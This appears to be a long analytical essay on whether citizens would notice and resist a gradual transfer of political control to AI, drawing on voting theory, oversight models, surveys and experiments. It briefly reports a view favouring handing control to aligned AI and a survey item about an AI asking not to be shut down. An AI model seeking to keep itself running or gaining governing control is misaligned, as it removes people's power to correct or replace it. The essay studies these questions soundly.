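In the example, AI help made study worthwhile by cutting its cost from $200 to $10. But a voter who uses an AI system to monitor AI is relying on the technology she is trying to monitor.

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, is optimistic about such help. He says in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) that AI makes intelligence cheap in the way that the printing press made information cheap. But his lab found a failure when it studied how AI models advise voters in Japan. Every model recommended the Japanese Communist Party to users who expressed left-of-centre views. Japan's major news outlets had blocked the models from reading their content, while the party runs a large newspaper with open archives.

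This could happen without anyone intending it, and a voter who asked only one question would have had no reason to suspect it. Asking a different model wouldn't have helped her much, because they all gave the same answer. One voter's mistake hardly matters in a national election, which is why Downs expects her to tolerate it. But if a million voters ask systems with the same gap in their sources, they all make the same mistake, and together they can decide who wins.

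Users also can't tell how accurate a system is from how convincing it sounds. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* discusses experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models persuaded people mainly by packing their arguments with information. Some of the most persuasive models were among the least accurate. After half an hour with such a model, a voter could feel much better informed but actually be worse informed.

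Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, is concerned about an earlier step, in which AI shapes what people think deserves their attention. Suppose a resident of Cincinnati asks a chatbot what she should worry about in this year's city budget. The chatbot might accurately describe the cuts to public pools but not mention that an AI system wrote the budget, which is the one fact that bears on political control.

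She could check the answers against sources that don't depend on AI, but this takes time. At the $20 an hour implied by the example, an extra hour and a half of checking would raise her cost from $10 to $40. Her expected gain is only $30, so she would be better off trusting the system or not bothering to inform herself. AI therefore saves time mainly for people who don't check its answers.

A voter who relies on an AI system can still be delegating rather than abdicating, as long as she could find out if it was misleading her and switch to something better. She doesn't have to do all the checking herself, because a newspaper or a university could test the main systems before each election and publish the results, as Hall's lab did. One good test could help millions of voters, who would only need to hear the results.

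### Oversight that waits for an alarm

Most citizens check very little of what their government does, but governments still get caught doing wrong. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered an explanation in 1984, when critics were accusing the US Congress of neglecting to oversee federal agencies. Legislators can use "police patrols", in which they look for trouble by examining a sample of an agency's work, or "fire alarms", in which they give citizens and organised groups the means to examine an agency's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators mostly prefer fire alarms, because other people do the watching and legislators spend time only on complaints that somebody cares about. Congress could therefore often keep control of agencies efficiently while appearing to neglect them.

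Rational ignorance weakens this kind of oversight much less, because it requires only a few watchers with strong reasons to look and a public that reacts when they find something, rather than millions of voters who study AI policy. The firefighters' union in Cincinnati has a strong reason to look, because the budget determines whether the city hires a new class of recruits. The union's chance of changing the outcome is also far better than one in 10 million. Reporters, opposition parties and rival software suppliers have their own reasons to look.

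An alarm works only if somebody has suffered harm, knows it, and can trace it to its cause. Sorota recounts how automated systems that monitored welfare benefits in the Netherlands contributed to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families. The scandal helped bring down the government in 2021. But the alarm came years after officials had started demanding money from innocent parents, and by then many of the parents were deep in debt.

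The Dutch case was also a fairly easy one for an alarm system, because each family received a demand for a specific sum and knew it had done nothing wrong. A gradual loss of political control would have no such victims. If a council slowly became unable to check its own budget, no resident would be notified, and each would lose a little influence that few had ever used. Leicht expects something similar with many of AI's risks, because early warnings may be hard to interpret and effects on society may appear only after long delays.

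An alarm also helps only if somebody can respond to it. The Dutch parliament could hold an inquiry, and the tax authority could in principle go back to having people examine claims. But if a government had let go of the staff who knew how to do the work without AI, citizens would learn that something was wrong and have no way to fix it. Alarms suit AI systems that make many small, reversible decisions, but they are a poor safeguard against an irreversible transfer of control.

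### How long attention lasts

Even if an alarm gets people's attention, they may not keep it up. Downs took up this problem fifteen years after his book on voting. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in which a problem leaps into prominence, stays there for a short time, and then gradually fades although it is still largely unresolved. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) lists his five stages, which might go like this for AI in government:

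1. Pre-problem: specialists worry about officials who can't check AI-written budgets, but almost nobody else does.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm: a scandal breaks, and politicians promise to put people back in charge.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress: the city learns that it would have to raise taxes to hire enough analysts.
4. Gradual decline of public interest: people become discouraged or bored, and another problem gets into the news.
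5. Post-problem: the issue gets only occasional attention, and most of the software is still in use.

Downs expected this cycle only for problems that meet three conditions. Most people suffer much less from the problem than some minority does, the arrangements that cause it also bring large benefits to a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself. AI meets the condition about benefits, since the same systems that weaken a council's control could save its taxpayers money. Whether it meets the condition about suffering depends on how many people it hurts. If AI put a small group of workers out of work, interest would probably fade, but if it threatened most people's income, they could hardly lose interest. AI is also more exciting than most policy problems, and will probably stay so while new systems keep arriving, though a council's procedures for reviewing a software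 contract are not exciting.

Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) review studies that test Downs's propositions. Critics object that he neglected how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, and how new institutions can sustain attention. Both objections apply to AI. It is tied to jobs, schools, energy prices and war, and any of these could bring it back into the news.

Institutions could be especially important because they can outlast the concern that created them. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* found that the US government's organisational activity on an issue peaks during or immediately after the height of public concern. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, opened in December 1970, eight months after the first Earth Day, and still exists. Citizens who were alarmed about AI for only two years could use that time to create an auditor with its own staff and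 a legal right to inspect government systems. The auditor could keep watching after they lost interest. This makes the attention argument considerably stronger, because it would require a burst of attention at the right time rather than constant vigilance. But the auditor would need people or tools capable of checking systems that surpass humans, and after interest faded it would have less public support in a conflict with a ministry or a large company.

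### What politicians do with attentive voters

Politicians have had good reasons to avoid AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among respondents who had read no political message, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. In the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign a petition about it, but only about 3% signed one when the survey gave them a link. Three percent of a country is still a lot of people, but a politician who relied on the 43% would have greatly overestimated how many would act.

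Few respondents knew much about the subject. When asked to choose among three descriptions of how chatbots such as ChatGPT work, only 24% picked the correct one, fewer than if they had guessed at random.

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether politicians could mobilise these people. They randomly assigned some respondents to read a fictitious politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points. In a follow-up about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

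These results count against the premise that politicians compete for attentive voters, at least as of 2024. Battiston and colleagues suggest that populist parties avoided the issue because the public held moderate views, while mainstream parties avoided it because talking about AI did not win support for their usual policies. Nobody knew who would win or lose in the long term, so parties didn't know whom to appeal to. However, reading one invented speech is a weak substitute for losing a job or living through a campaign, and the statements were about the economy, not who should govern.

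Some politicians have since taken up the issue. Leicht describes how Senator Bernie Sanders, who has long campaigned against corporate power, came to support a pause in AI development, while Senator Josh Hawley, a critic of big technology companies, began criticising AI labs. In Leicht's view, politicians attach AI to the causes they already have, so policy comes to depend on the public's mood about the economy or big business rather than on the details of AI. Politicians would then respond to attentive voters, but perhaps without addressing the most important problem.

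Hall thinks the large response is still to come. Americans dislike AI, but as of June 2026 he saw no organised mass movement against it, because it had not yet significantly affected jobs. He expects AI to become a top issue if that changes. Dislike alone may not lead to political action. A comment on Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026) says that AI ranked only 29th among Americans' most important issues, and that ten years of hostility to social media brought no meaningful political action. The second claim is overstated, since several states have passed laws restricting children's accounts, but these laws came slowly and did little to weaken the companies.

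When voters do mobilise over AI, they may not be thinking about political control. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) predicts that AI will become a key issue for voters but observes that arguments about humans versus machines have had limited political salience. It calls populism against institutions a better description of the dispute. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, similarly argues that political mobilisation will depend on whom people believe AI helps and harms. So a party could win by promising to protect jobs while its ministers still let AI systems write their policies.

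*Artificial Debates* expects competition for these voters to turn out worse. It predicts that an opportunistic political force will turn anti-AI feeling into a professional, radical movement, and dismisses the idea that sensible regulation would satisfy people. Such a movement could keep machines out of office, but its leader might concentrate power in his own hands or use AI to keep it.

Even a confused public can be good at blocking proposals. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to discourage states from regulating AI. Leicht notes that the opposition to such measures ranged from artists in Nashville to people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. They could oppose the proposal together without agreeing on what the law should say. He adds that the coalition began to divide once the question became what to do instead.

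Voters could block a formal transfer of power to AI in the same way, because somebody would have to propose it and people with very different reasons could unite against it. A de facto transfer involves no single proposal that they could defeat. To prevent it, they would have to agree on measures to adopt, such as paying for enough analysts or limiting how much of a budget AI may draft.

### Whether attentive voters would refuse

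People who pay close attention to AI could also decide, because of what they learn, to let it govern. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will respond strongly if they are losing power, but also says it "could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". It compares future human decision-makers to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

The best-informed voters would be the most determined to keep power if the attention argument is right, but the most willing to hand it over if the competence argument is. Lomasky's remark about reluctance doesn't settle which is right, since people might be reluctant only out of unfamiliarity, which would wear off. She herself suspects that frustration with politicians might overcome the reluctance, as might automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

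The premise is more plausible if it is only about abdication. A voter can believe that an AI system is excellent and still want to be able to dismiss it, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. An attentive voter would have good reason to want that power, since she would know that the system could change with its next update. Attention probably makes people more careful about the conditions for transferring control, even if it also makes them more willing to delegate.

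### Attention without leverage

This argument assumes that governments will still have to care what voters think, which the thesis of gradual disempowerment gives a reason to doubt. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* suggests, as a rough formula, that a group has power if it can coordinate and can use either violence or its work as leverage. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were too scattered and illiterate to coordinate. Workers in industrial societies can organise, and others need their work. In an automated economy, people might be educated and in constant contact but have no work that others need, so a strike would have no effect.

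Paying closer attention would help citizens coordinate, but they would still have nothing to withhold, so they might understand what was happening to them and be unable to change it. Damage to public understanding could make this worse. Qureshi summarises Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar's view that economic and epistemic losses compound each other, with economic disempowerment making it harder for people to resist.

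*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own property after they stopped earning wages, and that governments could tax AI systems' earnings. But the post also predicts that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. Those owners' attention to politics would matter a great deal, but everyone else would depend on them or on a government with less reason to listen.

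It is unclear how quickly citizens would lose their leverage. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* points out that services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse the country. This suggests that citizens could keep most of their bargaining power until machines did nearly all of the essential physical work, and then lose it fast. The post concedes that this is hard to test, because democracies would look healthy until shortly before they declined.

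Mass job loss is the event most likely to make voters pay attention, but it would weaken them at the same time. A sudden shock could still work in their favour. If unemployment rose to 10 percent within a year, AI would probably dominate the next election, and nine in ten workers would still have jobs and could strike. A slow decline in wages over fifteen years would be more dangerous, since no single year would be bad enough to cause alarm. *Democracy on Mars 2* points out that most democracies hold major elections only every four or five years. Voters would therefore have three or four chances to respond to the decline, and they might vote on other issues in the early elections.

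## What people say in surveys about rule by AI

Surveys have found that between 4% and 75% of people support AI making political decisions, though much depends on the question. Some surveys asked about an AI that decides on people's behalf, and others about one that takes a few seats in parliament or only gives advice.

### Seats in parliament

IE University in Spain ran two widely cited surveys. In January 2019 it asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". *European Tech Insights 2019* (2019) reports that a quarter were somewhat or totally in favour, although the figures for the eight countries average 29%.

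In January 2021 IE University asked 2,769 people in eleven countries how they felt about cutting the number of members in their national parliament and handing the freed seats to an AI algorithm, which could draw on people's data "to maximise your interests". In the university's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), 51% of European, 75% of Chinese and 40% of American respondents were in favour. Lechterman, who teaches at the university, takes the results as a sign of "a very strong attraction overall" to upgrading politics with AI.

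Support seems to have doubled in two years, but the six countries that took part both times changed by very different amounts:

| Country | In favour, 2019 | In favour, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 26% | 66% |
| Italy | 28% | 59% |
| France | 25% | 52% |
| Germany | 31% | 46% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 31% |

The new wording probably explains a good part of the rise in support, because it added two attractions, fewer politicians and a machine that works for you. A general warming to AI is unlikely to have raised support by 40 points in Spain and not at all in Britain. The promise of fewer politicians would appeal most where people resented their parliament. In September 2020 about 70% of Italian voters backed a referendum to cut their parliament from 945 elected members to 600, so some of the Italians who supported the university's proposal four months later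 may mainly have wanted fewer politicians. The university also used a different panel of respondents and dropped the "don't know" option, so people without an opinion had to pick a side.

The European majority was also narrow. The 51% matches a simple average of the nine European countries, in which Estonia counts as much as Germany. Weighting the countries by population brings the figure to just under 50%. With about 250 respondents per country, each national figure could be off by around six points either way. Only 16% of Europeans were strongly in favour, while 35% were somewhat in favour.

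In the same survey, people were much less keen on AI deciding things about their own lives. The university told them that AI can make decisions "with accuracy often surpassing humans" and asked whether they would rather have a human or an AI decide on their welfare payments. Only about a third of Europeans chose the AI. In Spain 41% did, though 66% would give AI seats in parliament. Some people may want AI in parliament partly to get rid of politicians, which would explain why they would trust it to help write welfare law but not to apply it. People may also be more careful with their own money than with a distant parliament.

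IE University's publicity made both results sound stronger than they were. Its 2019 press release, *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, added a comparison with politicians that was not in the survey question. Bischof, in *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*, then reported that a quarter of people would prefer AI to make policy decisions "instead of politicians". In 2021 the university's headline was that half of Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots, but respondents had agreed only to give up some seats. An algorithm with 30 seats in a parliament of 350, for example, could change the result of a vote only when the human members were closely divided.

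### Whether people think AI would decide better

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asks a more direct question in its Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which participants also vote on one another's answers. In 2025 about 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In Round 9, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the figure was 36.6%.

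The 37% who agree are a minority, though some accounts present theirs as the general view. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* attributes to "the global public" the belief that AI could decide better. The same post describes agreement as rising slightly with each round, but the later figures show no lasting rise. The other 63% do not necessarily disagree, since some of them may be unsure. Still, 37% is a large share, given that Labour won the 2024 British general election with 34% of the vote.

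Another figure from the project has circulated in two versions that can't both be right. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) gives the same two numbers. The second version is almost certainly correct, because the project describes asking people how much they trust each actor to act in their best interests, not which one they trust more.

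Those two numbers imply that between 30% and 58% of people trust a chatbot but not their officials. The share is 30% if everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, and 58% if nobody trusts both. The 58% is the highest of several estimates. The Collective Intelligence Project reported 50% in another post and 55% in its summary of the year.

Acting in someone's best interests is also easier for a chatbot than for a politician, because a chatbot usually helps one person at a time. A council member who closes one neighbourhood's pool to keep another's open has to disappoint somebody, and so would an AI in her position. People who trust a chatbot to help with their letters might stop trusting it once it had to set a public budget.

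People also trust the companies behind the chatbots much less than the chatbots themselves. In the project's summary of 2025, only about 34% trusted AI companies. This supports the suspicion that a disinterested machine would appeal less to voters once they thought about who owned it.

### Help and decisions

People who think AI would make better decisions than their representatives may still not want it to decide for them. In Round 9, the project asked people how they would most like community decisions to be handled. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides on their behalf, while 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Even if everyone in the 3.7% thought AI would do better than their representatives, nine in ten of the people with that view preferred another arrangement.

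The low support for rule by AI partly reflects a reluctance to delegate to anyone when people have the option of deciding for themselves. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, which is what elected representatives do. In practice, most citizens don't go to council meetings, and somebody else decides for them. Among the roughly 130 respondents who wanted to delegate, about three in ten preferred an AI to a human. AI would probably get more support if people could choose only between an AI and a politician, which is closer to the choice voters would face.

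In Round 9, a third of respondents also said they would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than go through a longer meeting in person. The project counts this as a form of assistance, but the AI would be making the decision. The share who chose the AI is nearly nine times the 3.7%, perhaps because the alternative here is a long meeting. People who can't spare an evening for local politics might accept AI decision-making that they would reject in principle.

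Respondents were less willing to use AI when its output would become binding. While 38% would use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would make that common ground the basis for new policies or rules. About 27% would let an AI represent their arguments, but fewer than 10% would send one to a meeting in their place.

Respondents also preferred AI help to human help. For example, 47.8% wanted help from an AI in deciding how to spend local taxes, while 28.0% wanted it from a human. And 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report on what it would mean for their household. The project concludes that people want to be empowered, but warns that giving up control could still become the default. Even the help people want carries some of that risk, because residents who all relied on one AI system's reports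 would have no independent way to judge the options.

People are less enthusiastic when AI would help politicians. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024, as part of a project called TrustTracker. They asked how far people would support two uses of AI in politics over the next few years: "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Answers ran from 1, for no support at all, to 5, for complete support. These were the averages:

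| Use of AI | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting parliamentarians | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

All four averages are below the midpoint of 3. Almost half of the British respondents gave no support even to AI that only advises, and nearly four in five completely rejected AI that makes decisions. In Japan, support for the two uses differed much less, so the distinction between advising and deciding seems to matter less there. Some British politicians share the public's unease. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, an article about the survey, mentions that the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT.

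The British results are hard to reconcile with the 31% who supported giving seats to an algorithm in 2021. Even if everyone outside the "nearly four in five" had been in favour, support in 2024 would have been only a little over a fifth. The 2021 wording included a promise of fewer politicians and an algorithm devoted to the respondent's interests, while the 2024 wording included neither and mentioned robots. Opinion may also have changed, since ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Pickering and colleagues excluded people who answered "don't know" or skipped a question, which removed a quarter of their British sample, so their averages describe only people with an opinion.

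### Who would let AI decide

If people want AI because they are weary of politics, support should be highest among those who trust politicians least. Comparisons between countries offer some evidence for this. Spain and Italy were the most enthusiastic European countries in 2021, and Europeans in that survey said ending corruption was the most important step to improve their belief in democracy. Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind the 2019 survey, also thought its result was probably related to mistrust of governments and politicians.

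Pickering and colleagues tested the idea more directly by measuring trust in government and support for AI in the same people. In Britain, people who distrusted the government were no more willing than others to let AI take decisions. In Japan they were slightly less willing, which is the opposite of what the weariness argument predicts. Support there was only 0.2 to 0.3 points out of 5 higher at the top of the seven-point trust scale than at the bottom. They also cite a German study by König in which people with populist views were sceptical of AI in politics.

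People who distrust the government might expect it to choose and instruct the AI, so that an AI minister would serve the same politicians. The 2021 question avoided this problem because it described an algorithm that would maximise the respondent's own interests. Disgust with politicians may therefore increase support for rule by AI only when people believe that politicians won't control it. Trust in the current government is also an imperfect measure of disgust with politicians in general, so the British and Japanese results weaken the weariness argument but don't refute it.

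The attention argument suggests that people who know more about AI are more determined to keep power, and surveys give some idea of whether this is true. British graduates were somewhat more supportive than others of AI that helps MPs but less supportive of AI that takes decisions. Japanese graduates were also less willing to let AI decide. But in both countries, people who said they knew how AI could help them were more willing to let it decide. Having a degree or feeling confident doesn't show how much someone knows about AI. If the confidence comes from using AI every day, support for AI decisions could grow as more people use it, even if they learn nothing about how to keep it under control.

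Younger people are generally more favourable than older people. In 2021 over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 supported giving seats to an algorithm, while most people over 55 opposed it. Older people were also less supportive of AI decisions in Britain and Japan. But the 2019 survey found no significant difference between age groups. If today's young adults keep their views, support will rise as they replace older voters, but nobody has followed the same people for long enough to know whether they will.

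Given the age pattern, the 36.6% in the Global Dialogues is probably higher than it would be among adults in general. The project recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% of those in Round 9 were under 35. They were also disproportionately urban and digitally engaged. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* calls the participants "a representative sample of the globe", but the project warns in its Round 9 post that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. The round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The other surveys also took place online, so they may have missed people who rarely use computers and might have the strongest objections to rule by AI.

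### Imaginary systems

The competence argument concerns AI that makes better political decisions than people do. Few respondents have seen AI make a political decision, so researchers have to ask them to imagine it. When the project asked people in Round 9 to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*, 90% of Europeans preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI.

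These answers are the best survey evidence against the competence argument, because people refused the AI after accepting, at least nominally, that it would do better. One popular explanation in Round 9 was that humans should decide because they are affected, while the AI is "not affected at all". At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with it. For these people, a better record would not give an AI the right to rule, because what matters to them is who decides.

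But about a third of respondents did not rule out AI that makes the rules. Others may have been unable to take seriously the assumption that the AI would be perfectly accurate. Someone who knows that chatbots make things up may agree to imagine an accurate one and then answer with the real one in mind. Her answer could become more favourable after an AI system had run the buses well for ten years, but it could also become less favourable. In 2021 Spaniards were the Europeans keenest on giving seats to an algorithm, but IE University's *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024) found that about half of them expected AI to be misused in elections. People could consistently hold both views because the two questions concern different uses of AI, but campaigns could already use AI in the way the second question described.

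These questions also left unclear whether people could later overrule or remove the AI. Someone who supported giving it seats may have assumed that voters could take them back at the next election, which would be delegation rather than abdication. Someone who said that AI should never make the rules may have pictured a ruler that nobody could dismiss. The surveys therefore don't show how many people would accept abdication. To find out, researchers could describe the same AI system to everyone but tell only half of them that parliament could reverse its decisions and replace it. Any difference in support would show how much people value that power.

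## What experiments show about accepting and resisting AI decisions

Researchers have tested how people react when an AI system makes a government decision and, in one case, how they react when the government can no longer manage without the system. They randomly assigned people slightly different accounts of the same decision and compared their answers.

### One budget, three decision-makers

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, compared three ways of deciding the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German-language online panel the same pie chart of spending and a text of about 250 words whose last paragraph varied. One group read that politicians in the EU's institutions decide the budget, as they do now. A second group read about an algorithm that would decide it alone, and a third read about an algorithm that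 would propose a budget for the politicians to pass.

Respondents then rated the arrangement from 1 to 5 on all three kinds of legitimacy. For input legitimacy, they said whether people like them could influence the decision. For throughput legitimacy, they said whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. For output legitimacy, they said whether the process would achieve EU goals such as better transport links and, separately, whether they accepted the decision. The table shows how far each arrangement scored below politicians alone.

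| Measure | Algorithm alone | Algorithm proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Throughput legitimacy | 0.35 lower | no clear difference |
| Achieving EU goals | 0.22 lower | no clear difference |
| Accepting the decision | 0.35 lower | no clear difference |

Starke and Lünich expected the algorithm to score higher than the politicians on both measures of output, partly because earlier research had found that people often see algorithms as objective. It scored lower on both, although the budget was identical. People apparently judge results partly by who produced them. This is a problem for the competence argument, because a machine might have to govern noticeably better than politicians to be rated as highly.

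The differences were modest. The largest, for input legitimacy, corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, so the choice between politicians and an algorithm explains only about 6% of the variation in those answers. The experiment may also understate people's objections. Respondents who read about the algorithm deciding alone still rated the politicians' role at 2.63 out of 5, perhaps because many of them assumed somebody was supervising it.

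Respondents thought the shared arrangement gave citizens less of a say than the present system but was just as fair and effective. People accept this use of AI most readily, but because the algorithm does the drafting, political control could in practice pass to it without their noticing.

The sample limits how far these results can be generalized. The panel's members volunteer without pay, mostly because the topics interest them, and 59% of the respondents had been through higher education. They were also imagining the algorithms of 2019, before ChatGPT was released. AI does not lower legitimacy in every role. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) found that a tool showing people one another's experiences made decisions they disliked seem more legitimate.

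### How much weight, and for which tasks

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024) reports three studies in Britain. Respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred AI that advises these people to AI that decides by itself. Experts are unelected too, so being unelected doesn't seem to be enough alone to explain why respondents gave AI less weight than experts.

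A given weight is hard to translate into influence in a real institution. Suppose a nine-member council gave an AI system three votes, a quarter of the new total of twelve. Whenever the human members split five to four, the AI would decide the result. If it had no votes but drafted the budget, its formal weight would be zero, but it could determine far more of what the council did. Someone who wants AI to have only a small weight might therefore agree to an arrangement that gives it a lot of influence.

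Acceptance also depends on what the decision is about. Haesevoets and colleagues found that people accept AI more readily in decisions with little ideological charge. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, similarly report that people in Britain and Japan are fairly open to AI that handles routine administration but less supportive of uses beyond that. These findings fit the competence argument's prediction that people would first hand over decisions where they agree on the goal.

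However, officials and suppliers can influence whether a decision looks ideological. Software that ranks recreation centres by cost per visit sounds like routine administration. A resident who thinks a half-empty pool is worth keeping for the children who use it would dispute that measure, but only if she knew the software used it.

### Why people feel they lose control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, use principal-agent theory to explain people's unease. Political scientists also use this theory to study how legislatures (the principals) delegate to experts (their agents). Unlike a human agent, an AI system may have no interests of its own, but its training data or a badly specified goal can still lead it away from what the principal wanted, and this may be just as hard for the principal to detect.

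An agent far more capable than its principal is also difficult to monitor or overrule. Wuttke and colleagues identify three ways in which this could happen with AI:

- Assessability: officials and citizens can't understand how the system reaches its decisions.
- Contestability: people have no effective way to challenge a decision.
- Dependency: the government has lost the staff who used to do the work, so it can't stop using the system.

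These problems closely match the means of control that separate delegation from abdication, because people can't check a system they can't assess, overrule one they can't contest, or dismiss one they depend on.

Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success". AI does routine tasks well at first, which wins trust and encourages governments to use it more widely. The problems of control then become more visible, and public support falls.

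About 1,200 people in Britain took part in an experiment to test this. Each read three short texts, about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work, as they do now. Others described AI doing it with clear benefits, and the rest added a paragraph about one of the three problems. After each text, people answered questions about trust in government, loss of control and whether the state should use more AI.

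The benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a 7-point scale, but they also raised people's average sense of lost control from 4.14 to about 4.5.

The warnings had much larger effects. The score for loss of control rose to 5.43 when the text warned of dependency or that AI decisions are hard to assess, and to 5.36 when it warned that they are hard to contest. Trust in government fell below its level after the texts about human officials, even though the texts with warnings listed the same benefits of AI. Depending on the warning, between 66% and 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

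This experiment comes close to separating support for delegation from support for abdication. The texts about benefits and dependency described the same services, but in the dependency text the government could no longer manage without AI. Replacing officials with useful AI raised the score for loss of control by 0.36 points, and the dependency added about 0.9 more. People appear to mind being unable to return to government without AI considerably more than they mind the AI itself.

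Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. First, participants read that their government can't do without AI and were then asked whether they were losing control, so the text almost gave them the answer. The change in whether they wanted more AI is better evidence, since the text didn't give them that answer. Second, the experiment had no version in which human officials were equally opaque and impossible to challenge or replace. People might have disliked that just as much, which would mean they were objecting to unaccountable government in general.

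The experiment also tested only administrative tasks, such as assessing a tax return under existing law, and not political decisions, such as setting the tax rate. If people feel a loss of control when AI assesses their tax returns, they would probably feel a greater loss if it set the rate.

Reassurance may be less effective than warnings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2023 experiment in Belgium in which general information about AI ethics had little effect on people's trust or their support for government AI projects. Their earlier views about privacy and government predicted both better. The British warnings described specific problems, however, so reassurance might also work better if it were specific, for example if a government could point to a working appeals process.

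The British experiment supports the attention argument's premise that people who notice an abdication will refuse it. But the participants noticed because a researcher had described the problem to them in writing. Citizens who hear about government AI mainly from ministers or suppliers are more likely to get something like the text about benefits, which raised trust. Opposition would then depend on someone else warning them in time.

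### Uses that people find unacceptable

In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 Americans about 100 ways to use or treat AI. Each person rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons received the lowest average rating, 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant and treating it courteously received the highest, 6.01.

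Respondents also ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability. Together, these five judgements predicted 91% of the variation in the average ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted 70%, so people could still resist an AI system they considered safe and useful.

The five judgements probably explain acceptance less well than the 91% suggests, because someone who dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. When Eriksson and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of each use equal influence on its scores, the five judgements predicted 47% of the variation, which is still substantial.

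Benefits counted for less when an organisation used the AI than when people used it themselves. For personal uses, a rise of 50 percentage points in the share of people who saw a benefit was associated with a rating about 1.4 points higher. For organisational uses, the estimate was only about 0.5 points and could have been due to chance. The same rise in the share who saw reduced accountability made almost no difference to ratings of personal uses, but lowered ratings of organisational uses by about half a point. People would have to be convinced of a political AI's accountability as well as its results.

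People accept some uses of AI in government more readily than others. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study by Arnesen and colleagues in which people viewed AI more favourably for settling refugees or helping welfare recipients into work than for parole decisions. One possible reason is that a parole board has to judge whether somebody deserves to go free, and people may think only another person can judge that. A mistaken parole decision can also keep somebody in prison years longer than necessary or put the public in danger.

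People in the American survey were quite comfortable with an organisation shutting down an AI system that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, giving it an average rating of 5.24. If they hold to that view, they would be hard to persuade to accept a charter that protected an AI ruler from removal, even if they treated the ruler politely.

### Whether better AI or worse officials would change minds

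If people reject AI because they think it makes poor decisions, they should become more willing to accept it as it improves. In the American survey, people with more experience of AI found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was only 0.22. This correlation also doesn't show that experience changed their minds, since people who like AI have more reason to use it.

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two surveys from before and after the launch of ChatGPT, each with about 1,500 people representative of the Swiss population. Acceptance of AI fell between the two surveys and demand for human oversight of decisions rose, although AI had improved greatly.

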